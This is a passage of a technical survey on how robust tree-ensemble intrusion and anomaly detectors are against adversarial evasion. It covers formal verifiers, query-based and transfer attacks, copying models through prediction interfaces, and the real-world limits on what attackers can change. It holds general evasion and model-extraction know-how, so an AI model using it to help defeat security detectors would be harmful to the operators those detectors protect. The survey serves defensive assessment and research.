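The published version added altered images during boosting, with a new set for each of the 1,000 trees and a limit of 28 pixels. It needed trees of depth 6 and had the same weakness in the other norms. The resulting model was also much harder to measure. The exact solver was still running after a day, so the reported L0 distances are the best it found in an hour. They were larger than those of the support vector machine, but both sets are upper bounds, so they do not prove which model is more robust.

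### A quick certificate

Exact solvers are too slow for many large models, but a simple calculation can sometimes prove that no evasion exists. Andriushchenko and Hein find the lowest value each tree can output within the budget, then add these minima. The model's score can't be lower than this total, so if the total reaches the alarm threshold, every input within the budget raises an alarm.

Around (0.60, 0.5), an L∞ budget of 0.08 keeps the rate between 0.52 and 0.68 and the pressure change between 0.42 and 0.58. No threshold lies in either range, so the minima are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. They add up to 2.4, which certifies the alarm.

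With an L1 budget of 0.12, the calculation fails to certify an alarm that is in fact safe. Tree 1 can fall to −0.8 if the attacker uses most of the budget on the rate, and Tree 2 can fall to −0.6 if the attacker uses it on the pressure change. Tree 3 stays at +0.5, so the minima add up to −0.9. But the budget is too small for both changes, and the lowest score the attacker can reach is +0.6.

L∞ budgets avoid this problem, but the trees can still reach their minima at incompatible feature values. Suppose one tree gives −0.6 for rates below 50 and +1.0 otherwise, while another gives +0.9 below 50 and −0.5 otherwise. Their sum is +0.3 below 50 and +0.5 otherwise, so they always raise an alarm. Adding their separate minima gives −1.1, a score that no input can produce.

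When each tree has only one split, a program can fix this easily by grouping the trees that test the same feature and finding the minimum of each group. In the example, that minimum is +0.3. The result is exact in L∞ because each feature affects only one group and can move within its allowance independently of the others. A deeper tree can test several features, so the groups are no longer independent and the sum of minima is only a bound.

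To measure how loose the bound is, Andriushchenko and Hein compared it with the true share of test samples that a model misclassifies or can be made to misclassify within an L∞ budget. For ordinary one-split models on eight datasets, adding the minima tree by tree overstated this share by at most 2.1 percentage points. With trees of depth 4, the error was sometimes much larger. On handwritten 2s and 6s with a budget of 0.3, the true share was 89.6% but the bound gave 100%, so it certified none of the images, although about one in ten was safe. The gap was also large on a dataset of RNA sequences (37.6% against 47.1%), but small on one pair of traffic signs (6.0% against 6.1%).

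The bound was usually much tighter for models trained to withstand such changes, so it is useful for checking a model designed for certification but is a poor measure of an ordinary model's fragility.

### Tighter bounds for larger models

Chen and colleagues' verifier gets a better bound by checking which leaves can occur together. Two leaves from different trees are compatible if their boxes overlap. If every pair of boxes in a set overlaps, at least one input lies in all of them, so a program only has to compare pairs to know whether a combination of leaves is possible. If we draw each leaf as a point and join compatible leaves with lines, a possible combination is a clique, a set of points that are all joined to each other.

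Because listing every clique would take too long for a large model, the verifier splits the trees into small groups, lists the possible combinations within each group and adds up the groups' minima. This removes contradictions within groups but not between them. Merging groups tightens the bound, and merging them all gives the exact answer. The user can stop at any stage and still have a valid bound.

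On the particle-collision data, the exact solver took an average of 68 minutes per sample, while this verifier took 1.3 seconds. On the handwritten 2s and 6s, the times were 23 seconds and 0.6 seconds.

Chen and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed number of features, the time needed for an exact answer grows only polynomially with the size of the model. This result has limited practical use because the upper limit it gives is still about 10²⁸ steps for 100 trees with 16 leaves each and eight features, as in the robot data.

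The method works with a box of any shape, so an analyst can let the features an attacker can control vary widely and hold the others fixed. At a message rate of 60, for example, the three-tree detector raises an alarm for every possible pressure change. An attacker who controlled only the pressure readings couldn't stop that alarm, even though the sample is only 0.10 from a missed attack in L∞ distance.

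VoTE, the verifier introduced in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, takes a more exhaustive approach. It works through the trees one after another, divides the inputs into regions with a constant score, and drops impossible combinations as it goes. One of its tests used models that predict whether two moving vehicles will collide, from six features such as speed and direction. VoTE checked 3,000 test samples to see whether the prediction was correct and stayed correct when every feature could change by up to 0.05. These are some of the results for boosted trees:

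| Trees | Maximum depth | Accuracy (%) | Correct throughout the budget (%) | Time for all samples (seconds) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 5 | 93.4 | 44.5 | 1 |
| 25 | 5 | 93.8 | 40.4 | 2 |
| 25 | 10 | 95.7 | 34.0 | 69 |
| 25 | 15 | 96.0 | 33.8 | 511 |

The largest model was the most accurate but the least robust, so choosing by accuracy alone would have selected the model whose verdict was easiest to change. The smallest model has up to 10³⁰ combinations of leaves, yet VoTE needed only a second to check it, which shows that many of those combinations cannot occur in practice. VoTE's developers considered it practical for up to 25 trees and data with few features, but working detectors can have hundreds of trees.

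*Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2021) describes a later version that avoids some of the work. It first calculates a rough range of outputs for a whole region of inputs. If that range doesn't settle the question, it divides the region and tries again. Its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of trees. It can also check requirements other than robustness, and Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used it to check ten properties of models for avoiding aircraft collisions.

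*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) presents Veritas, a verifier that builds a combination of leaves one tree at a time. At each step it extends the most promising partial combination, optimistically assuming that every remaining tree will contribute its best compatible leaf. If it runs out of time, it can give a proven limit on the score and usually the most extreme input found so far. The gap between the limit and that input's score shows how much remains uncertain.

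Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with the clique method on 1,260 distance searches, using a digit model with 50 trees of depth 5 for each digit. Veritas proved that its distance was exact in 99% of the searches. The clique method reached the same distance in 84.5% and a looser one in the rest. Veritas was more than 1,000 times faster in 59% of the calculations. When the researchers looked for the highest possible score over much larger regions, in models with 25 to 500 trees, Veritas found the exact answer three to five times as often as the clique method.

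In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), verifying a model on its test data still took anywhere from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the dataset, and the time grew exponentially with the size of the model. Boosted trees took about a tenth as long as random forests. It is unclear from that study how much of the variation came from the depth and number of trees, but boosted trees were also faster in the vehicle test when the sizes were equal. With 25 trees and a maximum depth of 10, VoTE took 69 seconds for the boosted model and 286 for the forest. Exact checks are now practical for some intrusion detectors too, and researchers ran them on network flows in 2026.

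A proof of this kind applies only to the samples that someone has checked. No useful classifier can be robust everywhere, because an input beside a boundary changes class after a tiny move. The share of attacks a verifier certifies therefore depends on which attacks are in the test set, and a new attack may start much closer to a boundary. The verifier also has to use the same numerical precision as the detector. If one stores numbers with 32 bits and the other with 64, they could compute slightly different scores for the same input, and near the alarm threshold those scores could fall on opposite sides of it.

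## What a detector's answers reveal to an outsider

A verifier needs the complete model, which an outsider seldom has. But an outsider who can only observe the detector's answers may still learn the boundary between inputs that trigger an alarm and inputs that don't.

### Four levels of access

An outsider who has the full model knows every split threshold and leaf value, and can calculate the nearest attack that it would miss, just as the defender can. Only computing time limits this calculation. It doesn't require sending anything to the detector, so it raises no alarms.

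Some interfaces return a score, or the probability calculated from it, with each verdict. In the three-tree detector, the nine cells have eight different scores, so the score almost identifies the cell. Scores also show an attacker's progress before the verdict changes. At a message rate of 60, lowering the pressure change from 0.5 to 0.3 leaves the alarm on, but the score falls from 2.4 to 0.9. Rounding the probabilities to one decimal place hides some of this information. They then take six different values instead of eight, and the cells that score −0.2 and +0.2, on opposite sides of the alarm threshold, both show 0.5.

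An outsider who sees only verdicts gets at most one bit from each answer. Narrowing a threshold's range from 20 messages per second to 0.1 therefore takes at least eight answers, and a working model may have thousands of splits. But an evader doesn't need to find them all. In the three-tree detector, for example, the threshold at a pressure change of 0.2 never affects a verdict. The detector raises an alarm exactly when the rate is at least 50, or when the rate is at least 45 and the pressure change is at least 0.4.

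Physical systems further limit what an outsider can learn from a detector's answers. Sensor readings and message timing vary, so the same attempt can fall on different sides of a threshold. Anyone looking for the edge of the alarm region also has to send some inputs that raise alarms, and an intrusion detector is designed to report these, whereas a web service might ignore a thousand odd requests.

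At the last level, the outsider has no access to the detector but has similar data, such as recordings from another car of the same model. The outsider can train a surrogate model on these data and study that instead. This raises no alarms, but it works only to the extent that the surrogate and the detector make the same mistakes.

### Why a gradient-based test can mislead

Many robustness tests were designed for neural networks, whose scores usually change slightly when an input changes slightly. A tester who sees only scores can estimate the slope by changing one feature a little and dividing the change in the score by the change in the feature. Inside a flat cell of the three-tree detector, every such estimate is zero, so the test has no direction to follow. The detector then looks robust at (60, 0.5), although a missed attack lies just over 10 messages per second and 0.1 bar away.

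Near a threshold, the estimated slope is nonzero but depends on the size of the test change. At a rate of 50.05 and a pressure change of 0.1, lowering the rate by 0.1 reduces the score by 1.8, which gives a slope of 18. Lowering the rate by 0.2 reduces the score by the same amount, which gives a slope of 9.

A test that makes larger changes doesn't depend on slopes. With the rate divided by 100 and an L∞ budget of 0.12, there are four ways to change both features by the full budget, and one of them reaches the missed attack that scores −0.9.

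Researchers had already encountered this problem in neural networks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a machine-learning conference and got around seven of them. Some of the defences made gradient-based tests fail even though altered inputs could still fool the model. Boosted trees also make these tests fail, although nobody designed them as a defence.

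### Three tests of the same models

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) measured how much the choice of test matters. They trained a random forest and an XGBoost model on each of four security datasets: phishing web addresses, two collections of network flows (UNSW-NB15 and NF-ToN-IoT) and encrypted web traffic (HIKARI-2021). They then altered samples with three tests that query the model. Two used the model's scores, one to estimate gradients and the other to guide a random search, and the third used only its verdicts. Each test could change every feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

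Their robustness index is

RI = (1 / ε_max) ∫ Acc(ε) dε, with ε running from 0 to ε_max

Acc(ε) is the model's accuracy when the test may change each feature by up to ε, and ε_max is 0.3. The index is the average of Acc(ε) over all values of ε up to 0.3. If these changes never altered a verdict, the index would equal the model's ordinary accuracy.

| Dataset | Model | Ordinary accuracy | RI, gradient estimation | RI, random search | RI, verdicts only |
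|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
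| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

Random search brought XGBoost's index down to between 0.30 and 0.46 on the four datasets, but someone who used only gradient estimation would conclude that it was hard to fool on all of them. The difference between the two tests was stable over five repeats with different random seeds. Its average on each dataset was between 0.53 and 0.58, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035.

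Gradient estimation used 220 to 1,680 queries per sample at each budget, depending on the number of features, while random search used 150, so the unequal query counts don't explain the result. Giving gradient estimation ten times as many steps on the phishing data did not change XGBoost's index.

Gradient estimation worked better against the random forests than against the boosted trees. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute this to smoother boundaries from averaging, but a forest's averaged output is still flat between thresholds. The forests also had deeper trees, with up to 12 levels versus 6 for the boosted trees on two of the datasets, and 8 versus 5 on the others. Deeper trees can have more splits and smaller cells, so a small test change to an input may cross a threshold more often.

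The verdict-only test nearly matched random search on NF-ToN-IoT, which has 10 features, but was much weaker against XGBoost on HIKARI-2021, which has 83. Withholding scores may therefore make evasion harder when there are many features, although a larger query budget might offset this.

The low index values are less certain estimates of real risk. Rajhans and Khawarey used only 300 samples per test, and 120 for the verdict-only test. Accuracy also covers benign samples, so the index mixes missed attacks with false alarms. The tests did not have to keep the features valid. For example, they could change the packet count and byte count separately, although the packet count limits the byte count in a real flow.

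The phishing data have a related problem. Rajhans and Khawarey describe the features as having two or three possible values, so many altered samples contain values that no real web address could produce. A feature that is either 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the test could lower a 1 to about 0.85. This change would cross a threshold only if it were close to 1, as some are in the handwritten-digit models, so where the thresholds are placed may explain some of XGBoost's apparent fragility.

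XGBoost is less fragile on the corrected CIC-IDS2017 flows, where Zaro proved that it would still detect at least 99.3% of the tested attacks at the larger of two perturbation budgets.

Rajhans and Khawarey also retrained the models on two datasets after adding altered samples equal to 25% of the training data. On the phishing data, XGBoost's index under random search rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while its ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.001. On UNSW-NB15, the index rose by just 0.075. The random forest's index rose from 0.184 to 0.340 on UNSW-NB15 but fell from 0.769 to 0.720 on the phishing data. The same random search produced the added samples and the test samples, so some of the gain may apply only to that search. XGBoost also improved slightly under the other two tests on UNSW-NB15, which suggests the benefit was somewhat broader there.

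### Explanations that change while the alarm stays on

An altered input can mislead an analyst even if it doesn't stop the alarm. The three-tree detector raises an alarm at (60, 0.5). SHAP values divide the difference between that score and the score at a quiet reference moment, (40, 0.1), among the features. The message rate accounts for 2.25 of the difference and the pressure change for 1.85. If the attacker lowers the pressure change to 0.39, the alarm stays on and the message rate still accounts for 2.25, but the pressure change accounts for only 0.35. The analyst may then investigate a burst of messages and overlook the forged pressure readings.

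Rajhans and Khawarey measured this drift with an explainability stability index:

ESI = 1 − (1 / ε_max) ∫ D(ε) / D(ε_max) dε, with ε running from 0 to ε_max

The drift D(ε) is the average absolute change in the SHAP values at budget ε. The index is 0.5 if the drift grows linearly with ε, and close to 0 if nearly all of it appears at the smallest budgets.

With samples altered by gradient estimation, the index was 0.056 to 0.159 for XGBoost and 0.140 to 0.287 for the random forests. The lowest value, on HIKARI-2021, is what the formula gives when all the drift is already present at the smallest of the nine non-zero budgets. XGBoost's verdicts on that dataset hardly changed, so explanations can drift even when verdicts are stable.

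It is less clear that a random forest's explanations are more stable than XGBoost's. The index measures how early the drift appears, not how large it is. Drift sizes are also hard to compare, because the SHAP values were in log-odds for XGBoost and in probabilities for the forests. Under random search, XGBoost had the lower index on two datasets, the random forest had the lower index on HIKARI-2021, and the models tied on NF-ToN-IoT.

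### Copying a model through its interface

Someone who can query a model can also try to copy it, then study the copy without raising more alarms. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) did this in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* with single decision trees they had trained in their own accounts on BigML, a commercial prediction service. BigML returned a confidence value with each prediction. Because that value depended on the leaf, it showed when a changed input had reached a different leaf. Copying one tree took 1,150 queries and another took 4,013, and both copies agreed with the originals on every tested input.

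In a separate test, rounding the confidence values to three or four decimal places made more leaves share a value, which severely weakened the copying method for all but two of the classification trees. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that ensembles would be harder to copy, but they didn't test any. Adding up the trees' outputs hides the individual leaf values, and a large model divides the input space into far too many cells to visit one by one.

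Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) showed in *From Counterfactuals to Trees* that more informative answers let an outsider copy a model exactly. They assumed an interface that returns counterfactual explanations, each of which gives the nearest input with a different verdict. For the input (60, 0.5), with the rate divided by 100 and distance measured in L∞, one such answer would reveal both thresholds, 50 and 0.4.

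Their method is guaranteed to reproduce every verdict of a tree ensemble, but it can require an enormous number of queries. In the worst case, the number grows in proportion to (n/p)^p, where n is the number of different thresholds and p is the number of features that have any. For the earlier example of 100 thresholds on each of the robot's eight features, that is about the number of cells. In experiments, random forests needed far fewer queries, and the number grew more slowly than the size of the forest. Khouna and colleagues suggest that large forests contain redundant splits, like the three-tree detector's threshold at 0.2. Their theory covers boosted trees, but they tested the method only on single trees and random forests.

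According to *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), this method requires counterfactuals within a region that the user chooses, which few services provide. The paper also tested whether more common explanations help someone copy a model. Ranking features by SHAP value gave no overall advantage. LIME, another explanation method, also returns ranges of feature values, and these improved the copies by 6.7 percentage points on average. But the ranges came from the distribution of the data, not from the model, so an attacker with similar data could calculate them without the service.

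Magara and colleagues copied random forests using at most 1,000 queries and no explanations. The copies agreed with the originals on 91.3% of test inputs for a crop dataset and 73.4% for handwritten digits, so withholding explanations is weak protection by itself. However, the method needed models that returned probabilities, some similar data and knowledge of the type of model.

There is little direct evidence on boosted trees. *TrEEStealer* (2026) finds only a few studies of copying decision trees through queries. The survey *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) describes a security study by Kuppa and Le-Khac in which copying gradient boosted trees worked better with counterfactuals than with predictions alone.

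A copy that agrees with the detector on 91% of ordinary inputs may still be wrong near the decision boundary, where evasion happens. But an evader needs only an altered attack that escapes the real detector, not an accurate copy.

### When an altered input transfers

An altered input transfers when it was made to fool one model but also fools another. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) explains transfer by noting that models trained on similar data tend to divide the possible inputs in similar ways.

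The surrogate and the detector don't divide inputs identically, though. In the earlier four-row example, the benign row had a rate of 44 and the slowest attack a rate of 56. A surrogate might put its threshold at 53 and the detector at 50. An attack with steady pressure would then escape the surrogate but not the detector if slowed to 52 messages per second, and would escape both if slowed to 46. An input that only just fools the surrogate is therefore less likely to fool the detector too.

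In malware detection, *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) similarly found that inputs altered in a single step against a surrogate neural network transferred to a random forest better than inputs refined over many steps, which had fitted the surrogate too closely. The surrogate also doesn't have to resemble the target. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026), inputs altered using logistic regression succeeded against language models about as often as those altered using XGBoost (50.5% against 50.1%).

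Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, used a large collection of network flows to test whether attacks altered to fool a neural network also fool other models. Alatawi altered the attacks in eight ways and gave them to 14 other models, including boosted trees. The published detection rates cover a mixture of 230,879 ordinary attacks and 205,224 altered ones. The last column below estimates the rate for the altered attacks alone, assuming each model still caught the same share of ordinary attacks.

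| Model | Ordinary attacks (%) | Mixture (%) | Altered attacks, estimated (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LightGBM | 98 | 87 | 75 |
| XGBoost | 97 | 74 | 48 |
| CatBoost | 97 | 69 | 38 |
| Random forest | 97 | 65 | 29 |
| Neural network used as surrogate | 92 | 57 | 18 |

Across all 15 models, the same calculation gives an average evasion rate of about 56%. This matches the figure in the body of Alatawi's paper, although the abstract gives 41%.

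LightGBM's lead may come partly from raising more alarms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of benign flows classified correctly. LightGBM's balanced accuracy implies a false-positive rate of about 6% on unaltered data, compared with about 1% for XGBoost. A fair comparison would set both models to the same false-positive rate.

Alatawi trained the surrogate and the other models on the same data, which an outsider would rarely have, and altered feature values instead of real packets. Both choices probably make evasion look easier than it is. Transferred inputs can also be much less effective than querying the target directly. At the larger of Zaro's two budgets, direct queries reduced one neural network's detection rate to 18.7%, while transferred inputs reduced it only to 75.8%.

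### Whether attackers have this access, or need it

In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) acknowledge that outsiders can't normally query an intrusion detector because it is an internal system. They also consider access to the model's gradients highly unrealistic. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is especially impractical when the detector's model keeps changing.

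Attackers may not need such methods either. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) cites abundant evidence that real attackers use simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning. Such tactics can work. An attacker who slows a flood of messages to 40 per second just to be inconspicuous escapes the three-tree detector without knowing anything about it.

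Surveys of practitioners support part of the objection. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who worked with AI about what outsiders could access. Organisations generally either let outsiders both query a model and see its outputs, or allowed neither. Research on evasion and copying often assumed more queries than real systems allowed. Even so, every type of attack in the study was possible against some of the systems. An earlier survey of 139 practitioners, *Why do so?* by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, found evidence that people had circumvented AI systems in practice.

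The objection seems strongest for a detector inside a plant, where an outsider can't see the verdicts and every failed attempt may alert an operator. It is weaker for a detector in a product that anyone can buy. A car's owner could test its detector privately, and other cars of the same model may use the same detector.

Defenders can also reduce the risk without changing the model, and *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that existing security measures are often enough. For an intrusion detector, these could include hiding scores from outsiders, limiting queries and investigating runs of nearly identical inputs.

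It can still be useful to test against an attacker with more access than a real one is likely to have. ElShehaby and Matrawy do so because a defence that withstands a strong attacker should also withstand a weaker one. For boosted trees, this reasoning holds only if the test can handle flat cells, where the model's output doesn't change. A gradient-based test may find nothing for reasons that would not stop an attacker who knows much less.

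## What an attacker can change in a physical system

Most of the tests described so far change the feature values in a detector's table directly. An attacker usually can't do that. They can send a packet, falsify a reading or delay a message, and the detector's software then calculates the features from the data it receives. An attacker may therefore be unable to produce some of the rows that would escape the detector.

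### Feature space and problem space

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formally distinguishes the problem space from the feature space. The problem space contains real objects, such as packets, programs or sensor signals. The feature space contains the rows of numbers that a model receives. A function φ, called the feature mapping, turns a real object z into a row x = φ(z).

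A feature-space attack looks for a change δ that makes the row x + δ escape detection. A problem-space attack has to modify the object itself. If T is the modification, the new row is

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where η stands for side effects, the changes in the features that the attacker did not want but could not avoid. Suppose an attacker of the three-tree detector aims for a message rate of 44 and a pressure change of 0.5, which scores −0.2 and raises no alarm. If falsifying the pressure takes two extra messages per second, the rate is really 46. The score is then +0.6, and the detector raises an alarm.

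Pierazzi and colleagues list four limits on T. The attacker must be able to make the change, and the altered object must still serve its purpose and look plausible to a person who inspects it. The change must also survive any automatic processing before the model, such as a noise filter.

"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" proves that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the real system's limits on the features. A feature-space attack guarantees a problem-space attack if the attacker can produce every allowed change in the features. That is a fair assumption for image pixels, but seldom for network traffic or sensor readings.

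A robustness certificate applies to real equipment more reliably than a successful evasion does. If a verifier proves that no row in a region evades the detector, then no real packet or reading that produces a row in that region will evade it either. A row that evades the detector, however, may not match any real packet or reading. The proof helps only if the region covers everything the attacker can do. If a feature is wrongly treated as fixed, the region leaves out changes the attacker can make, and the detector looks safer than it is.

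Real-world limits don't always protect a detector. Pierazzi and colleagues used a dataset of 170,000 Android apps to produce working malicious apps that escaped a well-known malware detector and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app on average. Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) published an extended version of the work under the same title. Physical systems may be harder to manipulate this way, because a controller may respond to a false reading and so change the other readings too, whereas extra code in an app need not affect what the app does.

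### Which features are controllable

Some features are calculated from others. The features that Hoque and colleagues used for their power-grid testbed include the number of packets in each half-second, their average size and their total size. The total is the number times the average, so a test that raises only the average creates a row that no traffic could produce. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026), which tests detectors on network flows, enforces several rules of this kind. Values can't be negative, packets and bytes come in whole numbers, retransmitted bytes can't exceed total bytes, and protocol fields stay fixed. The test can still change 23 of 29 features, and the researchers acknowledge that following these rules doesn't guarantee a flow that an attacker could send.

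Other features depend on the victim's machine. Zaro assumed that attackers control what their own machine sends and when, but not how the victim's machine responds or how the protocol software frames the exchange. That left 42 features that attackers could control, including the size and timing of outgoing packets and the duration of the flow.

Researchers disagree about which traffic features an attacker can change. Wang and colleagues give flow duration as an example of a feature an attacker can't change and the number of acknowledgement packets as one they can. Zaro treats flow duration as controllable but keeps the TCP flags, which mark acknowledgements, fixed. Both views may be right for different attacks, since an attacker copying files can do it more slowly, but a flood may need to be quick.

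Physical laws link sensor readings. In a power grid, for instance, the voltages determine how much power flows along each line, so a single false reading may contradict its neighbours. A tank level above the sensor's maximum reading would also be obviously fake. But in Hoque and colleagues' simulations, false readings that agreed with each other passed the standard consistency check. Physical laws therefore restrict an attacker who controls a few sensors, or knows little about the grid, much more than one who controls many and knows it well.

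Finally, the altered attack still has to work. Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification*, call an altered flow realistic only if a network could carry it and it still serves the purpose of the attack. Their review of the field, *SoK: Realistic Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, illustrates this with an attack that ties up a web server by holding connections open. The server closes any connection that has been silent for 30 seconds. Three altered versions might all fool a model:

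- With gaps of 22 to 28 seconds between packets, the attack still works.
- With gaps of 18 to 32 seconds, it is harmless, because the server closes the connection.
- A shortest gap of 26 seconds and a longest gap of 24 seconds is impossible.

According to the review, many studies feed such altered rows to a model without asking whether they could occur on a real network.

These limits can determine whether evasion is possible. The table below shows the lowest score that different attackers could reach starting from the sample with a message rate of 60 and a pressure change of 0.5, which scores 2.4 on the three-tree detector.

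| What the attacker can change | Lowest score | Evasion |
|---|---:|---|
| Pressure change only | +0.2 | Impossible |
| Message rate only | −0.2 | Possible |
| Message rate only, but the attack needs at least 55 messages per second | +2.4 | Impossible |
| Both, but the attack needs at least 55 messages per second | +0.2 | Impossible |
| Both, without limits | −1.7 | Possible |

An ordinary robustness test measures how far an input must change before the detector misses an attack. It would give the same distance for all of these attackers, so it would not show how they differ.

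### Charging stations and a clean room

*Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS* (Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues, 2025) tested boosted trees on two datasets from physical systems. One dataset records six features of electric-vehicle charging sessions: energy, cost, charging time, session time, connector type and charging speed. The original records were all normal, so an earlier study randomly altered 20% of the data and labelled the altered data anomalous.

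The other dataset comes from a small testbed that imitates a clean room for making semiconductors. Its 11 features include temperature, humidity, gas and air-quality readings, the state of the lights and the positions of two control knobs. The anomalies, such as excessive heat or humidity, arose while the sensors were running. An unsupervised detector trained on benign data supplied the labels.

The researchers assumed an attacker who doesn't know the detector but has its training and test data. They trained a small neural network as a surrogate and altered samples with four methods that follow the surrogate's gradients. The methods could change only continuous features and had to keep each one within its valid range. The perturbation budget ranged from 0.01 to 0.91 in L∞. The researchers then tested the altered samples on four tree ensembles and two other neural networks, a multilayer perceptron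 and one that the paper calls a deep neural network.

These are the detection rates without changes and with a budget of 0.21, for a method that builds up momentum as it follows the gradient:

| Model | Charging, unaltered (%) | Charging, altered (%) | Clean room, unaltered (%) | Clean room, altered (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| XGBoost | 90.8 | 74.6 | 97.0 | 85.1 |
| LightGBM | 89.2 | 72.4 | 96.3 | 88.1 |
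| CatBoost | 92.1 | 74.7 | 97.8 | 89.6 |
| Random forest | 91.0 | 74.4 | 95.5 | 86.6 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 92.7 | 83.0 | 58.2 | 56.0 |
| Deep neural network | 72.5 | 63.3 | 47.8 | 47.8 |

On the charging data, the tree ensembles lost 16 to 17 percentage points, while the neural networks lost 9 to 10. This is a little surprising, because the samples were altered on a neural surrogate and might be expected to work best against other neural networks. The multilayer perceptron started about level with the trees and finished well ahead of them. At the largest budget it still led, detecting 59.7% of the altered anomalies compared with 50.6% for XGBoost. The choice of method also mattered, since another method, which randomly varies the inputs as it alters them, left XGBoost's detection rate at 88.4% with the same budget of 0.21.

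In the clean room, the neural networks' detection rates also fell less than XGBoost's, but they started lower. The multilayer perceptron missed more than 40% of the anomalies before anyone altered them, while XGBoost still caught 85% afterwards. An operator choosing between the two would do better with XGBoost, despite its larger drop.

XGBoost's detection rate in the clean room fell from 97.0% to 90.3% at the smallest budget, 0.01, while the rates of the other tree ensembles barely changed. This may be because some of XGBoost's split thresholds lie very close to the anomalies. But the test probably contained only 134 anomalies, since every clean-room rate corresponds to a whole number out of 134, in which case XGBoost missed only nine more anomalies than before.

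The paper also gives misleading attack success rates. For XGBoost on the charging data at a budget of 0.21, it reports an average of about 3.6% across three methods. The figure should be about 24%, because the paper defines the success rate as the share of anomalies that the detector missed.

These results are weak evidence about attacks on charging stations. In a real session, the energy delivered depends on the charging speed and time, and the cost usually depends on the energy. Keeping each feature within its own range doesn't preserve these relations, so some altered sessions may be impossible, and an operator could catch them with simple arithmetic. A deeper problem is that the anomalies began as random changes with no purpose, so nobody can check whether an altered one would still do harm. The assumed access to the data probably also makes evasion look easier than it is.

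Meskini and colleagues also looked for ways to detect altered inputs. The best detector was a separate CatBoost model that they trained on altered and unaltered samples. Its F1 was 0.93 to 0.95 on the charging data and 0.99 in the clean room, even for alteration methods left out of its training. It ran in less than a tenth of a millisecond. An isolation forest trained without altered samples had an F1 of only 0.33 to 0.42.

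Another approach was to round the features to 16 levels and check whether the detector's output changed. For XGBoost, this gave an F1 of up to 0.79 in the clean room but only about 0.14 on the charging data.

The CatBoost result may not extend to other ways of altering inputs. The study left out methods that don't use gradients, such as random search, which was the most effective against XGBoost in Rajhans and Khawarey's comparison. It also didn't test an attacker who tries to fool the detector and the CatBoost model together.

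### Tests on other systems

Other researchers tested tree ensembles on different data and with different limits. Vitorino and colleagues used IoT-23 and Bot-IoT, two collections of network flows from internet-connected devices. Da Silva Júnior, Quincozes and colleagues, in *Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems Against Adversarial Attacks*, used power-system measurements and generated messages in an electrical substation protocol. Pashamokhtari, Batista and Habibi Gharakheili, in *AdIoTack*, sent real packets to household devices. Hoque and colleagues tested a random forest on their power-grid data and on a simulated grid.

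| Data | Models | Limits on the changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device flows | XGBoost, LightGBM, random forest, isolation forest | Ranges and combinations of values recorded for each kind of attack | XGBoost's detection rate fell from over 99% to 68% on IoT-23; LightGBM's fell to 26% on Bot-IoT |
| Power system and substation | XGBoost, two other boosted models and four others | A fixed setting for each alteration method | XGBoost's F1 fell on one dataset and rose on the other |
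| Household devices | Random forest | The changes had to work as packets on a live network | Evasion succeeded on several devices and was impossible on three |
| Power grid | Random forest | None in one test, physical feasibility in another | Macro-F1 fell to 0.34 without limits; the feasible changes also exposed a weakness |

Vitorino and colleagues took their limits from recorded flows, so the limits are approximate. A real attacker may be able to go beyond the recorded values, and a row within them may still be impossible to send. The search used only the detector's classifications and made up to 30 attempts.

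Some of the errors the search caused would matter little to an operator. In a version of the test where XGBoost also had to name the type of attack, its accuracy on Bot-IoT fell to about 65% when any wrong answer counted as a success for the search. When the goal was to make attacks look benign, accuracy stayed at 97%. Many of the wrong answers must therefore have named another type of attack, which would still raise an alarm.

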